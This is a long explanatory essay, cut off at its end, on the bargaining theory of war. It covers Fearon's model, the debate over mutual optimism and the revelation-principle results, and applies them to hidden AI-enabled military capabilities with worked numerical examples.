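# Private information about AI-enabled military power and the bargaining theory of war

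## Why states that could settle go to war: the bargaining model

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, usually territory or influence, and they can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so the theory tries to explain why the two did not agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war produced. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), this approach has replaced an older one in the field's widely used textbooks. In the older view, a state went to war because it wanted something enough to accept the losses of fighting for it, and identifying the motive was enough to explain the war.

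One of the theory's main explanations for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to lie about them. Artificial intelligence makes this explanation newly relevant because much of the strength it adds to an armed force lies in software, which a rival cannot count as it counts tanks or aircraft. Whether that makes war more likely depends on how hidden strength could cause a war, which a small model is enough to show.

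### The puzzle and the bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of the bargaining model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He sought to explain why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Even when a state gains more from a war than it spends, both sides would have done better to accept the same final result without fighting. An explanation therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such a deal. Fearon argues that several familiar explanations do not do this. For instance, the absence of a world government explains why nothing prevents a state from attacking, but not why it would choose to attack when a settlement would cost it less.

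Suppose states A and B dispute a stretch of territory. Let x be A's share of it, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes all the territory. Fighting also has a cost for each side, cA for A and cB for B, measured in the same units as the territory. A cost of 0.2 is as bad for that side as losing a fifth of the territory. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

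A prefers a peaceful deal to war if the deal gives it more than p − cA. B prefers a deal if it leaves B more than 1 − p − cB, which means that A's share must be less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, so the costs of war make a deal possible.

Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a fight in which each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Neither will accept less than that in a negotiation, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

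This literature uses *capabilities* for whatever determines a side's chance of winning, which is p in the model. *Resolve* is how much a side values the issue relative to its costs of fighting, and it enters through cA and cB. A state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if it would lose few soldiers, because cA and cB measure losses relative to how much each state values it.

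In this model, if A grows stronger and both sides know it, p rises, the whole range shifts towards A, and A gets a better deal. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

The result assumes that there is a true p, even if nobody knows it, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute is divisible. Fearon finds none of these assumptions very demanding. The last looks the weakest, since some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided. But he points out that states can usually add money or other concessions to reach a division both sides accept, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When rulers could have compromised this way and did not, he suspects that domestic politics stopped them more often than the nature of the issue did.

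### When both sides expect to win

Suppose the two players in the $100 example disagree about the odds, and each is certain of winning. A fight now looks worth $80 to each of them, so each demands at least $80, and $100 cannot cover both demands. The true odds have not changed, so some splits would still leave both better off than a fight, but the players cannot recognize them.

For the general case, let A believe that it will win with probability p and let B believe that it, B, will win with probability r. If they agree about the odds, p and r add up to exactly one. If they add up to more than one, the two sides are in a state of *mutual optimism*. A will accept no less than p − cA, and B no less than r − cB. These two minimum demands exceed the whole prize, and no deal exists, when

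p + r > 1 + cA + cB.

Fearon himself states only that such conflicting expectations shrink the range and could eliminate it. The exact threshold follows from his definitions by adding up the two demands. With costs of 0.2 on each side, the estimates must sum to more than 1.4 before bargaining becomes hopeless:

| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Least share each will accept | Sum of the two demands | Outcome |
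|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 left to bargain over |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 left to bargain over |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.10 | no deal |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 | no deal |

So two states can still settle despite moderate mutual optimism. If each puts its chance of winning at 0.65, they cannot both be right, but their estimates sum to 1.3, which is below the threshold of 1.4. The threshold is higher when war would be more costly. If each side's cost fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to 1.2, and the same estimates would rule out a settlement.

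The central claim of *The Causes of War* (1973, now in a fourth edition), by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, is that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. A 1973 notice in Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of war as a "dispute about measurements" of power, and reports his claim that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace better than a balance does. That claim fits the bargaining model if lopsided contests are harder to misjudge. Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War* quotes a passage from the new edition in which Blainey says that most nations entered their wars with unjustified optimism and that the leaders on each side expected victory. This pattern does not show that confidence caused the wars, since leaders may have been just as confident in crises that ended peacefully.

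Fearon distinguishes three sources of the disagreement. National feeling may cloud leaders' judgement, which is roughly Blainey's account. War may be so complicated that competent analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions about what a new technology or tactic will do. Or each side may have *private information*, something relevant to the war that it knows and the other does not, such as the quality of its troops or the content of its plans.

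Fearon treats private information as the only fully rational source of disagreement. He relies on the *common prior*, a standard assumption in game theory that two rational parties with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Not everyone accepts this assumption, and theorists also dispute whether rational states could remain mutually optimistic once each knew that the other was optimistic too.

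### Why the two sides do not simply tell each other

Fearon's main correction to Blainey is that ignorance alone does not explain war. If A and B disagree about p because each has facts the other lacks, they could share those facts, agree on an estimate of p and find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. A theory of war must therefore explain what prevents them from sharing what they know.

Fearon's second correction is that states can agree completely about relative strength and still fight. Suppose both put p at 0.5, and A's cost of war is 0.2. A does not know B's cost, which has a three-in-four chance of being 0.3 and a one-in-four chance of being 0.1. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 0.6 of the territory, B accepts in either case, and A has 0.6 for certain. If A demands 0.8, B accepts only when its cost is high. A then gets 0.8 three times out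 of four and a war worth 0.3 the fourth time, which averages 0.675. The larger demand gives A more on average, but it brings a 25 per cent chance of war. Scholars call this the *risk-return trade-off*, a choice between a generous offer that secures peace and a less generous one that risks war for a better deal. Fearon shows that it produces some risk of war under broad conditions, provided that A's own costs are not too large.

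A has no reason to believe B if B announces that its cost is low. If A did believe the announcement, it would reduce its demand from 0.8 to 0.6, so an irresolute B would make the same announcement as a resolute one in order to keep 0.4 of the territory instead of 0.2. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.8. A statement like this, which costs nothing to make and cannot be checked, is called *cheap talk*. Fearon proves for his model that cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose among demands at random.

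Fearon gives the July 1914 crisis as an example. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but a Russian government that was bluffing would have used the same words, and it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

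A state can persuade a rival of its strength or resolve with a *costly signal*, an act that a weaker or less willing state would not find worthwhile. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. These acts do not remove the danger of war, and some add to it. Mobilisation, for example, is convincing largely because it might start the war.

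A state's reason to mislead a rival, or *incentive to misrepresent*, differs between resolve and capabilities. A state mostly has reason to exaggerate its resolve. It may also exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, but it may want to hide that strength instead, since a rival who knows about a weapon or a plan can prepare for it. Lake and Wan give the example of a battle plan. The likely loser might concede if it saw the plan, but revealing the plan would ruin it. The likely loser would also be inclined to discount any plan it was shown, because it knows that nobody has reason to reveal a good one.

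### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's historical example of hidden capabilities is the Russo-Japanese War, which Japan began in February 1904 after months of negotiation over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning summed to nearly 1.5.

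Japan's intelligence service had given its government a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. The government also knew the quality of its own army, which was relatively untested and had changed over a decade of reform and training. Russia knew little of this. Through 1903 the Japanese government offered compromises. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, but they made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to fight.

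If Japan had announced that its army was better than it looked, this would have been cheap talk, and Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it meant to win would have been more convincing but much more dangerous. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904* describes a plan that depended on timing. Japan reckoned that Russia's Baltic fleet could not reach the theatre before October, and it opened the war with a surprise naval attack on the squadron at Port Arthur. If Russia had learned of this plan, it could have put the squadron on alert or sent reinforcements early.

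The Russo-Japanese War fits the theory well, though it is only one case and historians can interpret it in other ways. *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, an article that applies a modified bargaining model to the war, finds a combination of causes, including a commitment problem. It traces the information gap to individual leaders, societies and governments as well as to deliberate secrecy.

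Fearon himself had doubts about how common this kind of war is. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal capabilities. He also reasoned that if private information about strength often mattered, a rational leader who met unexpected firmness should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than it looked, and lowered his estimate of his own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He thought that leaders' limited ability to reason through a complicated war might be the more important source of disagreement about strength. These doubts count against simply assuming that more military secrecy means more war.

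### Commitment problems

The main rival explanation does not require private information. In a *commitment problem*, a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose that A is weak today and will be much stronger in a few years, and that both sides know this. A would promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing could hold it to the promise. If the expected shift is large enough relative to the cost of war, B does better to fight now, while its chances are good. B may do so just to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear an attack by A. Fearon sees something of this in 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. In this model, the two sides agree about both the current and future values of p, so better information would not help them.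 *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of this kind to a state that fears what a rival would do once it had powerful AI.

### What AI might do to the estimate of p

*AI-enabled military power* is the part of a state's fighting strength that depends on AI. It includes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, as well as targeting software and tools for attacking computer networks. It also includes less conspicuous uses, such as those Lindsay (2024) lists in *The More Dismal Science*: logistics and administration, the analysis of intelligence, and the planning and coordination of forces. Some of these uses are already in practice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the war in Ukraine the clearest case of a smaller conflict serving as a testing ground for AI-enabled warfare, and reports that armed forces elsewhere have since moved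 money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and command systems that incorporate AI.

Lindsay applies the bargaining model to these technologies and finds that they could affect every part of it. If AI makes one side stronger and the other side knows it, the terms of the settlement change and war becomes, if anything, less likely. If machines replace soldiers on both sides and war brings smaller losses, the bargaining range narrows, and smaller disagreements are enough to close it (though Lindsay doubts, given the war in Ukraine, that losses in such wars will in fact be small). If AI adds strength that the other side cannot assess, miscalculation becomes more likely. He expects this to be common, because many of the military uses that planners envision depend on stealth, speed and surprise, and a state that revealed them would help its rival counter them. Japan was in much the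 same position in 1904. Overall, Lindsay concludes that the effect of AI is indeterminate.

Others are more confident about the direction of the effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting" and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. It predicts that different parties will reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, also thinks that greater uncertainty about a rival's AI raises the risk of war, but accepts that a state that learned more about a rival's progress might become frightened and more dangerous.

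These are predictions, and they conflate two of the sources of disagreement that Fearon kept separate. A state may misjudge a rival's AI because the rival hides it, or because nobody, including the owner, can say with much confidence what the system will do in a war. Disclosure would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

Greater uncertainty does not necessarily produce the kind of disagreement that leads to war. If AI left both general staffs doubtful about their own chances, each might lower its estimate, and p and r could sum to less than one. The question is whether AI would make both sides so overoptimistic that p and r sum to more than one by a margin larger than the combined costs of war, which would close the bargaining range.

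## Formal models: can optimism lead two rational states to war?

A state that is confident of winning should ask why its rival is also willing to fight. Suppose state A is confident because its secret tests of a new weapon went well. If state B then prepares for war instead of settling, A has reason to suspect that B's tests went well too, and to lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. Since 2007, game theorists have argued over whether this reasoning rules out war between two rational states that are both optimistic.

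### The argument that rational optimists would not fight

Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) argues that they do, using a dice game as an example. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own number, and say whether they want to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number gains 1 and the other loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each pays a small fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody gains or loses anything.

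If Alice rolls a 4, three of Bob's six possible numbers are lower than hers and only two are higher, so the game looks worth playing. But Bob can make the same calculation, and he will decline if he has a 3 or less. If he agrees, he must have at least a 4, so Alice can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Then only fives and sixes are left in play, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should decline too. With only sixes left, every game would be a tie and both players would pay the fee, so neither ever agrees to play, whatever they roll.

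Fey and Ramsay then prove a general version for war. They assume that war happens only if both states stand firm. If either chooses to negotiate, they receive a settlement whose terms may depend on their actual strength but not on which state asked for talks. The states share a common prior, war costs more than settling, and both know when they are about to fight. Under these assumptions, no war occurs in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither state would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

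The proof is short. Take all the circumstances in which the two would fight. A must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from the settlement, or it would have negotiated. This must also hold for A on average across all those circumstances, and likewise for B. Let pA and pB be their average chances of winning, tA and tB their average shares under the settlement, and cA and cB their average costs. Adding the two conditions gives

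pA + pB ≥ tA + tB + cA + cB.

The chances of winning add up to one, and so do the shares. The costs would therefore have to be zero or less, which contradicts the assumption that war is costly.

The reasoning is close to that of a theorem the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. A fact is *common knowledge* if both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aumann showed that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, so the two cannot "agree to disagree." Economists used similar reasoning to show that two rational traders cannot both knowingly expect to profit from exchanging a risky asset, because each should wonder why the other wants the deal. Fey and Ramsay's version requires only that the coming war be common knowledge, not that the states know each other's estimates.

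The result also holds under some kinds of irrationality. Leaders who ignore unpleasant news, or who fail to draw conclusions from the absence of a warning, still do not fight in this model. The result can fail if leaders rule out what is true or have different priors.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that historians should reexamine wars they have blamed on shared overconfidence. For 1914, they suggest a commitment problem, which Fearon also saw, and cite Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, who thought Germany should fight while it could still come out fairly well. The theorem shows only that leaders who met all its conditions would not have fought because of shared overconfidence. It does not establish what German leaders believed.

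### The reply: optimism makes states gamble

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism can make two states bargain in a way that risks war, even if it doesn't make them prefer war to peace. In their model, state S is satisfied with the present division of a territory, while state D would rather fight than accept it. S makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if D refuses, they fight. D wins with probability ph if it is strong and with a lower probability pw if it is weak. D knows which it is, while S believes that D is strong with probability q. The costs of war are cS for S and cD for D.

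D accepts any share worth at least as much to it as war, which is ph − cD if it is strong and pw − cD if it is weak. S therefore faces the risk-return trade-off, now with the opponent's strength hidden instead of its cost of fighting. It can make a generous offer of ph − cD, which either kind of D accepts, or a low offer of pw − cD, which only a weak D accepts. If D is weak, the low offer saves S the difference, ph − pw. If D is strong, it brings a war that leaves S worse off than the generous deal by cD + cS. S gambles on the low offer when

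(1 − q)(ph − pw) ≥ q(cD + cS),

which is the same as saying that q is no greater than

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS).

Suppose that D has built a force of autonomous drones and knows from secret trials whether they work under electronic jamming. S has not seen the trials and puts the chance that the drones work at 0.6. War costs each side 0.1, and D now holds a tenth of the territory. D would win a war with probability 0.6 if the drones work and 0.4 if they don't, so k is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Because S's belief is above k, it offers D half the territory and there is peace. S keeps 0.5, which is more than the 0.46 it would have got on average from the low offer.

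If the drones matter more, so that D's chance is 0.7 if they work and 0.3 if they do not, S's average estimate of D's chance hardly changes, rising from 0.52 to 0.54. But k rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, above S's belief of 0.6. An offer that a strong D would accept leaves S with 0.4 of the territory. Offering 0.2 instead gives S an average of 0.44, because S keeps 0.8 if the drones do not work. S therefore makes the low offer, and war follows with probability 0.6.

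The wider gap has this effect only for some beliefs:

| S's belief that the drones work (q) | D's chance is 0.4 or 0.6 (k = 0.5) | D's chance is 0.3 or 0.7 (k = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low offer, war with probability 0.4 | Low offer, war with probability 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Generous offer, peace | Low offer, war with probability 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Generous offer, peace | Generous offer, peace |

If S puts the probability that the drones work at 0.4, it risks war even with the narrower gap, and widening the gap doesn't change that risk. At 0.8, S concedes enough to avoid war in both cases, though the wider gap requires a larger concession. The wider gap introduces a risk of war only if S's belief is between 0.5 and 0.67.

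In the formula, k depends on the size of the gap relative to the combined costs of war, so halving the costs has the same effect on k as doubling the gap. If AI made a rival's strength harder to guess and also lowered the costs of war, the two changes would reinforce each other.

War can therefore begin even when there is still a deal that both states would prefer to fighting. In the case that ends in war, S puts its own chance of winning at 0.46 and D, whose drones work, puts its own at 0.7. These estimates sum to 1.16, below the 1.2 at which no deal would be possible. D would accept 0.6 of the territory, and S would rather keep the remaining 0.4 than fight a war worth 0.36 to it on its initial beliefs. They fight because S demands more than 0.4.

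Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when q is at or below k, and D optimistic when D is strong. With these definitions, war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic.

### Whether a last-minute call would prevent the war

Fey and Ramsay had already considered models like this one in 2007 and did not accept them as examples of war through mutual optimism. When D refuses the low offer, S learns that D is strong. S would now prefer to make the generous offer, but the rules of the game do not allow it. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two states had a "hot line", at least one would always want to call with a proposal that the other would accept. They also doubted that a state can really bind itself to a single demand, and pointed to more flexible bargaining models in which patient states need not gamble.

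Slantchev and Tarar reply that a refusal may leave S optimistic. Suppose D is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong, with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of winning, respectively. If war costs each side 0.1, S begins with the lowest offer. If D refuses, S learns only that D is not weak. If S could then make a second and final offer, it would offer just enough to satisfy a moderate D, and a strong D would fight. This example assumes that D does not expect the second offer. A weak D that expected a better offer might also refuse the first, and S would then learn less from a refusal.

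They also work out what would happen if S could use a hot line without limit, reopening the talks after every refusal. D could not fight unless S let a refusal stand, so there would be no war and S would have no reason to concede anything. In the drone example, D would keep its tenth of the territory forever, although even a weak D would gain more by fighting.

They find the same flaw in Fey and Ramsay's own model. Suppose everyone knows that each side has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each, and that the available settlement gives D only 0.2. D would rather fight, but S can choose to negotiate, which imposes the settlement on D. Neither side has private information, so the peace has nothing to do with what either side infers about the other.

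For the same reason, Slantchev and Tarar think the comparison with trade is misleading. A trader who dislikes a deal can walk away and keep what he has, but a state that wants to avoid war has to offer terms that its opponent prefers to fighting. Another difference is that offering to trade suggests the trader has good private information, whereas a weak state may threaten war hoping for a better settlement. If weak states bluff, a rival's readiness to fight is poor evidence of its strength, and the reasoning that stopped Alice and Bob from playing is much weaker when applied to war.

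Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, trace the no-war result to two assumptions: either side can impose peace, and behaviour in the crisis cannot change the terms. Without the power to impose peace, war occurs whenever D prefers it to the fixed settlement. To test the other assumption, they give S a small extra gain, e, if it stands firm and D backs down. S now risks war if its belief that D will fight is less than

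e / (L + e),

where L is what S loses by fighting instead of settling. War is possible again, but a tiny gain brings back only a tiny risk. If L is 0.3 and e is 0.01, S stands firm only when it puts the chance of war below about 3 per cent. For a substantial risk, standing firm has to improve the terms substantially, as it does in the drone example, where the low offer could save S 0.4 of the territory.

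Fey and Ramsay had excluded such gains on purpose. In 2007 they gave an example in which a state that stands firm takes everything from one that negotiates. Both states then stand firm and fight, even though neither has private information. They regarded this as a war caused by posturing, and wanted a setting in which only mutual optimism could cause war. But in Slantchev and Tarar's account, optimism also causes war through hard bargaining. By excluding it, Fey and Ramsay addressed a narrower claim than most people mean when they say that overconfidence causes wars.

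### War when only one side is optimistic, or neither

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, dropped the assumption that war needs both sides' consent and raised a different objection. They also criticised Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism as a belief below k. Because k is the threshold at which S begins to risk war, the claim that war requires optimism becomes true by definition.

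The drone example supports this criticism. With the narrower gap, S puts its chance of winning at 0.48 and a strong D puts its own at 0.6. These also sum to more than one, so they are mutually optimistic in the ordinary sense, yet they settle. Fey and Ramsay also object that D knows the true odds and so cannot be called optimistic. They show that if D is even slightly uncertain about S, a weak D must sometimes fight too, and war no longer coincides exactly with optimism. This last point seems less damaging, since the chance that a weak D fights approaches zero as D's uncertainty does.

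Fey and Ramsay's own example concerns a new and unproven weapon. Each of two states is equally likely to be able to use it in attack, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither. They mention poison gas, tanks and early drones, and one could equally think of autonomous drones and the jamming equipment that defeats them. Each state knows only its own position. The chances of winning are as follows:

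| State's own position | Against a rival with the attack capability | Against a rival with only the defence | Against a rival with neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack capability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Defence only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each state half the prize. Either state can start a war, which reduces each state's payoff by, say, 0.05. Based on the averages, a state with the attack capability or the defence expects to do better by fighting than by keeping the peace, so it is optimistic. A state with neither is pessimistic.

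A careful state, however, reasons that its own choice matters only if its rival will not attack. In equilibrium, only states with the attack capability start wars, so a rival that holds back must have either the defence or nothing. A state with the attack capability beats these two types with an average probability of 0.6, which makes attacking worthwhile. A state with only the defence is optimistic because it has an advantage over attackers, but they will attack whatever it chooses. Its chances against rivals that hold back are just even, so it does not attack.

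Two states with only the defence are thus mutually optimistic and do not fight. A state with the attack capability fights a pessimistic state that has neither capability. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. They also prove that in all models of this type, where either side can start a war and the peaceful terms do not depend on behaviour, any equilibrium with war includes some wars without mutual optimism. The possibility that one side is optimistic makes some risk of war unavoidable.

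Mutual optimism is still relevant. All nine pairings in the table are equally likely, and war occurs in three of the four in which both states are optimistic and in two of the other five. The risk of war in this example is therefore 75 per cent when both states are optimistic and 40 per cent otherwise. Most claims about the causes of war require only that a factor be associated with a higher risk.

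In another of their examples, even pessimists fight. Two states each have a one-in-three chance of a hidden weakness. A sound state beats a flawed one with probability 0.65, and all other contests are even. If war lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, no state expects to gain from it on average. In one equilibrium, nobody attacks. In another, every sound state is expected to attack, so a rival that holds back must be flawed, and attacking it is worth 0.55, more than the 0.5 a state would get from peace. War then breaks out in eight of nine pairings. Every state does worse in this equilibrium than in the peaceful one, so the two have a strong reason to coordinate on peace if they can talk. The example shows that fear of attack can be self-fulfilling, but not that pessimists often start wars.

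Fey and Ramsay extended the argument to bargaining. In one case their model allows, each side is strong or weak with equal probability, a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.9, and war costs each side 0.08. In every equilibrium, a strong state refuses the offer it receives, even from a weak state. When a weak state faces a strong one, their initial beliefs make war worth 0.22 to the weak side and 0.62 to the strong side, so a deal that both preferred to war was possible. The weak side gambles that its opponent is also weak, as S does in Slantchev and Tarar's model.

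Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, restate the case with more emphasis on how uncertainty about victory can start wars. They add that if two states are mutually optimistic but at peace, giving one of them full information must lead to war. In the weapon example, suppose both states have only the defence and one learns exactly what its rival has. It will not attack, and neither would a fully informed state in any other position, because none has better than even odds against the defence. The rival can no longer infer anything from this restraint, so it returns to its original estimate of 0.57 and attacks.

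### What the answer turns on

The last result depends on the terms of the settlement being fixed. The informed state can see that its rival is about to attack out of overconfidence, and in reality it could offer the rival a little more than half to prevent the attack. The other results also depend on the models' rules, so the dispute is largely about which rules resemble an actual crisis.

One state can start a war alone, so Fey and Ramsay's later models are more realistic on this point than their first. Peace also has to be acceptable to both sides, as Slantchev and Tarar argue. To keep the peace with Japan in 1904, Russia would have had to make the concessions it refused, not just decline to fight. Its refusal is more like the low offer in the model than like a bet that two gamblers both accept.

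It is harder to say whether a state can correct a low offer in time. Many crises involve several rounds of proposals. But if S is known to improve its offer after every refusal, a weak D will refuse too, and S can no longer tell whether D is weak or strong. A refusal is informative only if, at some point, refusing carries a real danger of war. An attack that depends on surprise also leaves little time for another offer. If AI-enabled forces rely on speed and stealth as heavily as Lindsay expects, the single-offer model may describe them better than it describes slower armies.

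Private information about strength can still lead rational states to war, and only one of them needs to be uncertain. Fey and Ramsay would not call this mutual optimism, but they do not deny that private information can cause wars in other ways. A hidden AI capability adds to the danger of war when it could change the odds of victory by a lot relative to the costs of war and the rival doubts it enough to gamble that it does not work.

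## Formal models: hidden capabilities compared with hidden resolve

A state may be unsure how strong its rival is, or unsure how costly its rival would find a war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and A knows that it has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to A, whether B's cost of fighting is high or low. B's cost matters to A only because it affects which offers B will accept.

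If A knows B's cost but not B's strength, A does not know its own value for war. War is worth 0.6 to A if B would win with probability 0.3, but only 0.2 if B would win with probability 0.7. Game theorists use the term *private values* when a state's secret, such as its cost, affects only its own value for war, and *interdependent values* when the secret, such as its strength, also affects the other side's value.

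Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, illustrate the difference between hidden resolve and hidden capabilities with two crises. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew a good deal about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go to get what he wanted. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

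### Results that hold for any negotiation

The dispute over mutual optimism was largely about the models' rules, and real crises have no fixed rules. Fey and Ramsay therefore looked for "game-free" results, which hold whatever the rules are.

Their main tool is the *revelation principle*, which the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979. It applies to any negotiation in which neither state could do better by behaving differently. A mediator could replace such a negotiation by privately asking each state how strong or resolved it is, then carrying out the result the negotiation would have produced between two such states. A state that lied to the mediator would get what it could have got in the original negotiation by acting like a different kind of state. It had no reason to do that, so it has no reason to lie. Every such negotiation therefore has a counterpart in which both states tell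 a mediator the truth. If no truthful scheme can always produce peace, no negotiation can.

Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary, meaning that either state can reject terms that are worse than what it expects from war, given anything it has learned from the terms themselves. Their 2007 model, in which one state could impose peace on the other, does not meet this requirement.

### Hidden costs

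Fey and Ramsay prove that if both states know the chances of victory but each hides its cost of fighting, some procedure guarantees peace whatever those costs are. An arbitrator could divide the territory according to the odds, without knowing either side's cost. If A would win with probability 0.6, it gets 0.6 of the territory. War would give it 0.6 minus its cost, so A has no reason to fight, and neither does B.

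They also prove that any procedure that always ends in peace must closely resemble this one. If costs might be as low as zero, it has to give each state an average share exactly equal to its chance of winning, however resolved the state is. If resolute states got more, irresolute ones would imitate them, because doing so would carry no risk of war. A state can therefore profit from its resolve only in a negotiation that carries some risk of war. Under any rules, a state with a lower cost of fighting does at least as well on average as one with a higher cost, and runs at least as great a risk of war.

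States may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. In the earlier example of Fearon's risk-return trade-off, A's risky demand is worth 0.675 to it on average, while an arbitrator would give it only half the territory. A would therefore refuse arbitration if it could make an ultimatum instead. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find more generally that a state that could choose the procedure would choose an ultimatum, or something with the same result. So hidden resolve can still cause wars, but a different procedure could have prevented them.

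### Hidden strength

When the states know each other's costs but hide their strength, there may be no such procedure. Let pmax be the average chance of winning that A would have if its forces were as strong as they could possibly be, and let rmax be the same for B. Rearranged slightly, Fey and Ramsay's condition is that some procedure can guarantee peace if, and only if,

pmax + rmax ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

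This is the threshold for mutual optimism in the basic model, but here it applies to the strongest possible version of each side, even if both are actually weak. In a negotiation that always ends in peace, a state's average share cannot depend on its strength, because otherwise a weak state would claim to be strong. Every possible A must therefore get at least pmax − cA, the minimum the strongest A would accept, and every possible B must get at least rmax − cB. If these add up to more than the whole territory, every procedure leaves some risk of war. The theorem does not give the size of that risk.

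The drone example shows how this compares with the single-offer model. As before, S believes the drones work with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. Because only D has a secret, the test adds S's average chance of winning to D's chance of winning if its drones work, and compares the sum with a limit of 1.2.

| D's chance of winning if the drones fail or work | Sum of the two estimates | Result if S makes a single offer | Can any procedure guarantee peace? |
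|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1.08 | Peace | Yes |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 1.16 | War with probability 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.24 | War with probability 0.6 | No |

In the middle row, S's low offer leads to a war that an arbitrator could have prevented by giving D 0.6 of the territory. In the bottom row, a D with working drones wants at least 0.7 of the territory and S wants at least 0.34, which adds up to 1.04, more than the whole. Fey and Ramsay note that an outside power could make up the difference with a subsidy, here worth 0.04 of the territory.

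They also apply their condition to a 2003 model by the political scientist William Reed, in which one state knows the odds of victory and the other knows only the range they lie in. If every point in the range is equally likely, some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the combined costs of war are at least half the width of the range. An ultimatum guarantees peace only if the costs are at least the full width. When the costs fall between these two thresholds, an ultimatum therefore risks a war that another procedure could prevent.

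The results above assume that a dispute ends in either war or a settlement. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, also allow for measures in between, including sanctions and cyberattacks. They find that a state with a higher private value for war may then be less likely to fight one, or may get a worse settlement. This matters for AI because some of the capabilities in question are tools for cyberattack.

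### When the stronger side can ask for more later

Fey and Ramsay compare what negotiations can achieve, but not how the two kinds of secret affect a state that expects to bargain again. A state that accepts poor terms may reveal that it is weak and lead its rival to demand more, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Fearon (2007) argues in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that this effect can stop a government from using offers to find out which rebel groups are weak.

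Debs (2024) tests this worry with a two-round model in the working paper *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*. In each round, A makes an offer and B accepts or fights. If the fight is decisive, the winner keeps the territory in both rounds; if it ends in stalemate, A makes another offer. Debs compares this game with a version in which A can commit to its first offer and another with only one round.

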